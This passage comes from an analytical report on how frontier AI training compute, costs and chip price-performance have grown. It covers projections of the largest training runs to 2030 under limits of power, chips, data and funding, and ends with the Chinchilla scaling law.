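Some of this agreement is luck, because the component rates cover different years and different sets of models or chips.

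| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5-fold | since 2020 | Top five language models |
| Length of run | 1.4-fold | since 2020 | Top five language models |
| Length of run | 1.53-fold | since 2018 | Top ten models |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | since 2018 | Top ten models |
| Speed per chip | 1.41-fold | since 2018 | Top ten models |
| Price-performance | 1.49-fold | 2023–2025 | AI chips sold, weighted by spending |

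Epoch AI's analysis of run lengths used an older price-performance rate of 1.35-fold a year. Multiplying that by the growth in training costs would give 4.7 instead of 5.2. Even when the rates come from a single analysis, their product may not match the measured growth in compute. The three rates since 2018 multiply to 3.6, but compute in the same dataset grew 4.2-fold a year. The two figures differ because Epoch AI knew the chip speed for some models and the run length for others. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year.

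Run length, speed per chip and price-performance are also easy to confuse, since all three have grown roughly 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year. A chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much raises speed per chip but leaves price-performance unchanged. Nvidia's GB300 (2025) delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 (2016) but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so Epoch AI calculates a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar.

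### What a training run costs

Developers keep their chips after a training run ends, so charging one model for the whole purchase would overstate its cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, charged each model only for the value its chips lost during the run, a method called amortisation. They assumed that chips lose value because better ones come out, at 0.14 OOM a year, the rate at which price-performance was then improving. The calculation has two steps:

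value at start = purchase cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

amortised cost ≈ value at start × chip-years used × 0.32

The 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss, 0.14 × ln 10. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each, including servers and networking, and starts a 100-day run a year after the chips became available. Each chip is then worth 72% of its price, or about $21,700. The run uses 2,740 chip-years, so its amortised cost is about $19 million, compared with the $300 million it cost to buy the cluster.

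Cottier and colleagues applied this method to 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, and added the cost of electricity. They found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). As a check, they multiplied chip-hours by cloud rental prices. This roughly doubled the average cost estimate but hardly changed the growth rate, which was 2.5-fold a year.

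GPT-4 had the highest estimated amortised cost in the dataset, at $40 million, which is the value used up in making the model. Buying the hardware would have cost $800 million. That is closer to what a newcomer would have had to raise before starting, which is why so few companies could compete.

On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a final training run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network connecting them 17% and energy 9%. These figures exclude staff. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, the team also estimated the cost of the whole development effort, including staff, experiments and failed attempts. Research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of that cost, computing hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for 2% to 6%. The staff estimates are rough because the team inferred working time from lists of contributors, and Gemini's list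 had 941 names.

The estimated growth in costs and price-performance doesn't fully account for the growth in compute. If costs rose 2.4-fold a year and price-performance 1.38-fold (0.14 OOM), compute should have grown 3.3-fold a year, but Epoch AI estimated 4.2-fold for frontier models since 2018. Part of the gap may come from number formats, because the 0.14 OOM describes chips working with 32-bit numbers and omits the gains from switching to shorter ones. The cost estimates for Google's chips may also contribute. Google had never sold them, so the team had to guess at their cost from manufacturing estimates and comparable Nvidia products. Without the models trained on those chips, costs grew about threefold a year, which would imply 4.1-fold annual growth in compute.

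### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

The best recent cost estimate for a single training run is for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. Rental prices of around $2 an hour give this figure, and so does a calculation from depreciation and electricity. The two calculations are not fully independent, because both use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from vague public statements by xAI.

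The figure of 246 million hours may be too low. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to average 57% of their top 16-bit speed, well above the 38% to 43% that Meta reported for Llama 3.1. At 40%, the run would have needed about 350 million hours and cost around $700 million. The lower figure could still be right if xAI did some of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles faster.

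Taking the estimates as they stand, one can divide the growth between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025:

| | GPT-4 | Grok 4 | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Amortised cost | $40 million | $490 million | 12-fold | 2.9-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9-fold | 1.3-fold |

Higher spending accounts for almost four fifths of the increase on a logarithmic scale, about the same share as in the general trend. Cost grew faster than the 2.4-fold a year estimated by Cottier and colleagues, but slower than Epoch AI's current estimate of 3.5-fold. Starting from GPT-4's cost, a training run in July 2025 would have cost about $310 million at the lower rate and $740 million at the higher one.

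Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. No public estimate has yet reached that level. Poleg's *Old/New* tracks the highest training cost in Epoch AI's database, which by July 2026 was roughly ten times GPT-4's. The record has grown only twofold a year since GPT-4 because it has moved so little since Grok 4. As with compute, a more expensive run may have gone undisclosed.

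Total spending by the leading companies shows no such pause. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 33 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. These sums also pay for experiments and serving customers, so they can keep rising while the largest training run stays the same size. A forecaster who uses company budgets as a proxy for the cost of a training run will overestimate how fast that cost is growing whenever developers shift money towards inference.

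### Why price-performance rises in steps

Once a chip is on the market, its speed is fixed and its price changes little. In Epoch AI's data, an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. A dollar therefore buys almost the same amount of computation until buyers move to a new generation. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, reached the market in volume at the end of 2024. The averages below weight each chip's performance per dollar by how much buyers spent on it.

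| Quarter | Share of spending on Blackwell chips | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 20% | 1.3 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 2.0 |
| Q4 2025 | 79% | 2.3 |

Price-performance rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year. The 49% that Epoch AI reports is the slope of one line through both periods, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40%. Because the series contains only one change of generation, it is weak evidence of how much the next one will bring or when. The comparison between the P100 and the GB300 is better evidence because it covers several generations. It shows a 37-fold gain in about nine years, which also works out at 49% a year.

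Models benefit from a new generation of chips later than sales figures suggest. Grok 4 came out when Blackwell chips already made up most new spending, but xAI had trained it on H100s. A trend fitted to chip sales therefore overstates how much compute a dollar bought in that year's training runs.

Epoch AI's measure also differs from FLOP per dollar. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bits in each number, so that chips using different formats can be compared. If a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and doubles its FLOP per second, the measure stays the same, so FLOP per dollar could grow faster than 1.49-fold a year. However, the measure overstates the FLOP a dollar buys in a large cluster, because it assumes peak speeds that chips there don't reach and counts only the price of the chip, not the server around it.

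Chip prices also reflect profit margins and supply. Google's TPU v6e appears 2.5 times as cost-effective as a GB300, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, while the price of a GB300 includes Nvidia's large profit margin. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a graphics chip had risen about 30% that year because supply was tight. A developer renting the same chips as the year before therefore got less computation per dollar, even though the chips on sale were better than ever.

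### Carey and Garfinkel on the 2018 trend

Soon after OpenAI published its estimate that training compute was growing about tenfold a year, researchers disputed how much of the growth came from higher spending and how much from cheaper chips. OpenAI had presented the trend as a reason to prepare for far more capable systems, but Ryan Carey and Ben Garfinkel, research fellows at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, each found a reason for doubt in it.

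In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) compared the tenfold yearly growth in training compute with the price of computation, which was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Nearly all the growth therefore had to come from higher spending, and Carey estimated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, and that the US government could spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of national income, roughly the share the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Starting from the $10 million or so that AlphaGo Zero had cost, companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. The trend could last ten years only if specialised chips made computation a thousand times cheaper.

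Carey correctly calculates that compute takes 0.97 years to grow tenfold, but then mistakenly uses 0.97 as the number of orders of magnitude gained per year, which should be 1.03. With the correction, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years and the deadlines arrive a few months earlier, but the conclusion stays the same.

Carey was right that spending drove the trend and that growth at that pace could not last. But the trend broke down before money ran out, when the largest runs still cost a tiny fraction of $20 billion, as the small increase in compute from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 shows. Even Grok 4 cost only about a fortieth of $20 billion. This does not count against Carey's argument, which described the limits as upper bounds and allowed for an earlier end. But it does show that an upper bound is a poor guide to when growth will slow. *On AI and Compute*, which built on Carey's analysis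 in 2019, estimated that staying on the trend would require a project costing about $700 million by late that year. Nearly six years later, the largest known run was estimated to cost $490 million.

Carey's assumption about what companies could afford has held up less well. Carey used 2018 research budgets to estimate the most a company could spend, but investors and lenders have since provided much more. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing for Anthropic's data centres alone. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports a plan by a single private company that exceeds even Carey's limit for the US government. That plan covers far more than one experiment, so it does not break Carey's limits on what a single experiment could cost.

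*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* applies the same reasoning to larger numbers. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the chip industry for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, fourfold growth a year would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

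Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that if compute had grown faster than people realised, each increase in compute had achieved less than they realised. Suppose someone had believed that the progress from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero took the twelvefold increase in compute (1.1 OOMs) that Moore's law would have supplied. It had really taken a 300,000-fold increase (5.5 OOMs), so each OOM had produced only a fifth as much progress as this person thought. Since such growth in compute could not continue, Garfinkel expected progress to slow "pretty soon", at a level people would find underwhelming, unless something major changed.

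Garfinkel pointed out that people usually see rising research costs as a problem. The drug industry does, because its spending has grown exponentially while the flow of new drugs has stayed about the same. Anyone who took the opposite view of AI needed to explain why. Garfinkel discussed one possible explanation, that AI might need a certain amount of compute to match the human brain, but did not find it compelling. If it were true, faster growth in compute would bring that point closer, even if earlier increases had achieved little.

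*On AI and Compute* objected that nobody could measure the capability of AI systems precisely, so the news about compute might mean either that existing algorithms were worse than people had thought or that the systems were better. The essay conceded that the first reading was more natural. In the comments, one reader defended Garfinkel on narrower grounds, arguing that people who had forecast AI by extrapolating its visible progress, without knowing how much compute was behind it, should now expect advanced AI later than they had before.

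The inference about the past was sound, and later work on diminishing returns supports it. In the formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, ten times as much compute removes only 30% of the part of a model's loss that more compute can remove. Garfinkel was right that growth in compute would slow, but wrong that progress would become underwhelming. By Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute, yet it could write essays and simple programs, whereas AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. Developers had changed what they used compute for, so a return calculated from game-playing and image recognition was a poor guide to what language models would achieve.

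Garfinkel's comparison with drug development also did not account for how much customers would pay for the results. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, nearly twice what it spent on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It also had to cover staff and other costs.

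## Projecting training compute to 2030

Grok 4, the largest known training run of mid-2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, its average pace since 2020, it will reach about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP by mid-2030, 3,125 times as much as Grok 4. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 98 times as much. Halving the annual growth factor thus makes the 2030 projection 32 times smaller.

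Training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the speed of the leading AI clusters also grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold. Training compute can grow faster than cluster speed only while developers train models for longer or use more of a cluster's capacity for one model, so the fivefold rate can't last indefinitely.

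The table adds two other rates and shows what each would require in 2030. An H100-equivalent is hardware with the same top speed as one H100. The chip counts are based on a nine-month run at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. The power figures are based on OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts (GW) for about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and on the assumption that chips' computation per watt grows 1.28-fold each year.

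| Growth per year | Reason to assume it | Largest run in mid-2030 (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Frontier language models since 2020 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 165 million | 59 GW |
| 4-fold | Rate in Epoch AI's 2024 study | 5.1 × 10²⁹ | 54 million | 19 GW |
| 2.5-fold | Chip sales since 2024 | 4.9 × 10²⁸ | 5.2 million | 1.9 GW |
| 1.49-fold | Cheaper chips, fixed budget | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | 0.4 million | 0.14 GW |

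All US data centres together had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024. Fivefold growth would require one and a half times that capacity to train a single model, although using 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the hardware and power needed.

### An early check from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the highest estimate for any model so far, according to Our World in Data. If the record had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. At 2.5-fold a year, it would have reached 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It actually grew about 1.7-fold a year.

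The estimate fits what OpenAI has disclosed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. They were Nvidia Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would take about 109 days to perform 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* (2026) reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online for whatever comes next. A run of the same length on all of them would use about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If OpenAI finished it by September 2027, the record would be back on the 2.5-fold path.

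One model is weak evidence about a growth rate. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate, and many of those are the newest leading models, so another developer may have trained a model with more compute.

Projections also depend on their starting point. In 2024 Epoch AI started from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest training run and assumed fourfold annual growth, which gives about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, close to the estimate for Astra. Grok 4 used about 2.5 times as much compute as this projection gives for mid-2025. Starting from Grok 4 at the same growth rate would make the projection 2.5 times higher in every later year, even if Grok 4's size reflected one company's unusual choice.

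### Power, chips, data and latency

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be technically feasible by 2030, leaving aside whether anyone would pay for it. That is roughly 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 used. It is an eighth of what fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would give, but four times what 2.5-fold annual growth would give.

Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit developers would reach. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s took 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. A single campus might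 have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. To get more, a developer would have to spread the run over several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra.

Epoch AI estimated that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 to 90 GW by 2030 and that other uses would take 60 GW. If the best-supplied company got a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into a single distributed run, that run would have about 8 GW. Uncertainty about growth rates and current capacity widened the estimate to between 2 and 45 GW. New gas or solar plants could add more at a modest cost compared with the chips, but transmission lines typically take about ten years to build.

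Chip supply depends more on packaging chips with their memory, and on producing that memory, than on making the silicon. Epoch AI expected output to grow 30% to 100% a year. In its central estimate, one training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The data limit follows from a rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla scaling, that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting this into the formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives:

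training compute ≈ 0.3 × (training tokens)²

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP would need 2,300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI thought images and video might add the equivalent of another 400 trillion. Developers can also train on the same data more than once.

Nesov (2025) argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that developers will run out of text sooner. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, learn best from more tokens per active parameter than dense models do. A model that uses one in 32 of its parameters for each token may learn best from 240 tokens per active parameter. A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need 1,400 trillion tokens, almost three times as many as the indexed web contains. In one experiment, repeating a dataset up to five times worked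 nearly as well as using new text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. A commenter objected that the experiment used less than a trillion tokens and that larger datasets may already repeat the same facts in different words.

Developers may be able to get around the data shortage by having models generate training data, especially in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI guessed that this would roughly double the compute needed for a model. If so, the shortage would make training more expensive but would not stop it.

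Latency, the delay as signals pass between chips, is the last limit that growing training runs would reach. Training processes text in batches, and each batch must finish before the next can start. More chips allow larger batches, but beyond a certain size, making batches larger adds little to what the model learns. Larger models also have more layers, and each layer adds a delay to every batch.

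| Limit | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest feasible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Up to nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

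### How the inputs have changed since 2024

Hardware supply has kept up with the study's assumptions. If chip output grows 30% to 100% a year and chips get 44% faster each year, the total computing power sold should grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. It has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The world had between 1.5 and 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 and about 20 million by the end of 2025.

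Sites are also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites are now approaching 1 GW, so at this pace one would reach 5 GW, the top of the study's range for 2030, before the end of 2028. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled even faster, every seven months. Meta's planned Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. In nine months at 40% utilisation, it could perform 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 70% of the 2.5-fold projection for mid-2030.

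Epoch AI's study allowed the largest training run 26% of the world's AI chips, with a range from 16% to 40%. That looks much higher than the share developers actually use. Astra's 100,000 Blackwell chips are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or little more than 1% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

The share of the world's chips used in a single run matters almost as much as the growth rate. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year from 20 million H100-equivalents, it would reach about 1.2 billion by mid-2030. A nine-month run on 26% of that stock would use about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, while one on Astra's share would use about 1.5 × 10²⁹. An estimate of what is feasible is therefore a poor guide to what developers will choose to train.

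### Longer runs and longer building times

Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer runs, but runs should soon stop getting longer. If a run takes too long, a rival can start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish first with a better model. Suppose better technology raises the value of each hour of training at a rate *r* a year. For a fixed release date, the value of a run of length *L* is then proportional to *L* × e^(−*rL*), which is greatest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, so *r* = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

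The uncertainty in these rates gives a range from 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep getting 1.4 times as long each year, they will reach the limit around May 2027 (90% confidence interval: August 2025 to September 2029). Without longer runs, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Three years at the lower rate would reduce the 2030 projection from 1.6 × 10³⁰ to 5.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Developers could compensate by using more chips, including some added partway through a run. If Astra's training took about 109 days, OpenAI could still more than double the length of its next run.

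Construction may also slow growth. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and building the new chip factories needed for a $300 billion investment takes four to five. Because returns are uncertain, investors will want to see the results of one expansion before they pay for the next, so longer lead times slow growth. Extrapolating the 2025 trend gives OpenAI a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI's adjustment for lead times moves this to around 2035.

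So far, investors have not waited for results as long as the argument assumes. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the forecast, but the company planned to triple it in 2026. Builders can also work faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Longer lead times still seem likely to matter once expansion depends on new chip factories.

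### Chip sales and the leading labs' share

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts growth since 2024 at 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI also finds some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, arrives in volume. There was no such lull in sales of Google's chips. The computing power of those Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

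The total stock of chips has grown faster than sales, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow to that rate.

The leading labs' computing power has grown faster than the world's stock of AI compute because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. To illustrate how long this could last, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 80% in about three years. In practice the limit would come sooner, because Google, Meta and xAI also want chips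 for their own models.

Once the labs can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, their compute can grow no faster than the world's total. The compute used for a single training run can grow faster than its developer's total for a while, because a run currently uses only a small part of that total, but this leaves a smaller share for the developer's other work.

### The case for a slowdown after 2028

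Nesov's argument starts from the cost of the leading cluster, which was rising 2.35-fold a year. It was $22–28 billion for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, and was projected to reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Abilene was due to reach a top speed of about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP per second in 2026, up from about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ for the hardware OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. That is an increase of about 3.55-fold a year.

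Nesov considers $140 billion borderline plausible but doubts that anyone will spend $770 billion unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute grows only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4-fold a year. Training compute would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

One commenter suggested that in a slowdown, chip production might grow 1.3-fold a year and chips might get 1.2 times as fast each year, so compute would grow about 1.55-fold a year. Nesov found this plausible and reached the same figure by assuming investment grows 1.1-fold a year. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045.

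Other comments concerned the price of chips. Nvidia's large profit margins could shrink and make computation cheaper, but Nesov calculated that this would save at most 2.8 years. Another commenter warned that chip companies fund research from sales, so if spending on chips stopped growing, chips might also improve more slowly, which would make the slowdown worse than Nesov originally estimated.

Even if Nesov is right, the slowdown would have only a modest effect on 2030 and would mainly affect the following decade. A $140 billion cluster in 2028 could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, as much as the 2.5-fold projection gives for mid-2030. But that schedule may be too optimistic. Nesov calculated that Abilene could support a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, but Astra used less than a quarter of that. Nesov also conceded in the comments that the sites needed for 2028 might come one to three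 years late.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic, concluding that growth in compute, investment, data and energy can probably continue until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown, while extensive automation of AI research could speed growth up. The two views differ less than they seem to, because Epoch AI argues that continued growth is feasible, while Nesov questions whether AI will earn enough for anyone to keep paying for it.

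### Money at the end of 2026

Spending plans were still rising in the autumn of 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend up to $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The four had spent about $410 billion in 2025.

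This is 1.8-fold growth in spending. If price-performance also rises 1.49-fold, the companies can buy 2.7 times as much computing power as the year before, close to the recent growth in chip sales. To keep sales growing 2.5-fold a year until 2030, spending would have to rise 1.68-fold every year. The four companies would then spend about $5.9 trillion in 2030, or about 5% of the world's current output. The 2.5-fold projection is therefore cautious only if the largest training run takes a growing share of the chips.

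The companies can no longer pay for such growth out of their own earnings. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They have borrowed to cover the difference. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this made it easier for financial stress to spread.

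Investors had become more nervous by then. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). That same autumn, Stanford's AI100 study concluded that scaling was hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way", according to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026).

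Observers disagree about whether money is the tightest limit. Using Anthropic's expansion as a test case, Epoch AI argued in August 2026, before the fall in share prices, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading labs. The Information describes capital rather than computing hardware as the main bottleneck, and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. At that price, the 59 GW needed for fivefold growth would cost almost $3 trillion, compared with about $95 billion for the 1.9 GW needed for 2.5-fold growth.

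A fall in funding would take time to affect training. Since large data centres take about two years to build, much of the hardware for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction. A lasting loss of confidence in late 2026 would therefore affect training mainly from 2029, although a developer short of cash could decide against a large run at any time.

### Why a single run has become a poorer guide

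All the hardware OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. Astra's estimated training compute is about 4% of that. The rest was available for experiments, other models and serving customers.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, which had received the larger share in 2024. A very large training run competes with both for chips. Transformer quotes You's estimate that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the beginning of 2025. In You's view, tying up about half of its chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible".

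Customer demand makes this trade-off harder. Axios reported in April that Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand, so paying users ran into usage limits and outages. A developer in that position loses revenue whenever it moves chips from inference to training. Buyers are also shifting to hardware that suits inference, which depends heavily on memory and on connections between chips. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Inference capacity can therefore grow even if training compute does not.

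A lab's total research compute can rise while its largest training run shrinks. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, but GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up post-training, as it did with Astra.

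Reinforcement learning also makes it less clear which compute counts as part of a training run, because other models may score the attempts. OpenAI said that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Researchers could reasonably include or exclude those models' compute when measuring the run.

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by first projecting a developer's total compute and then estimating what share will go to its largest run. The share is harder to estimate because managers can change it within months. If OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in a year and the share going to its largest run rose from 4% to 10%, which requires no additional chips, that run would grow tenfold, twice as fast as the long-run trend.

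## Forecasting overall capability from compute

A forecaster who expects a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030 still has to work out what the resulting model could do. Forecasters usually estimate the model's loss from its compute, adjust for better algorithms, and then look at how some measure of overall capability has risen with the adjusted figure. Predicting loss works very well, but the later steps rely on trends that have changed since 2024.

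### From compute to loss

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known scaling law. They trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model gains parameters, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. The team estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

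The formula is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer with ten times as much compute could multiply both by √10, or about 3.16.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
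| E | 1.6900 | 1.6900 |
| A/N^α | 0.0835 | 0.0564 |
| B/D^β | 0.1632 | 0.1182 |
| Loss | 1.9367 | 1.8646 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.072, or just under 4%, and perplexity from 6.9 to 6.5. A second would lower the loss by only 0.051, because each tenfold increase removes about 29% of the loss remaining above E, the irreducible loss.

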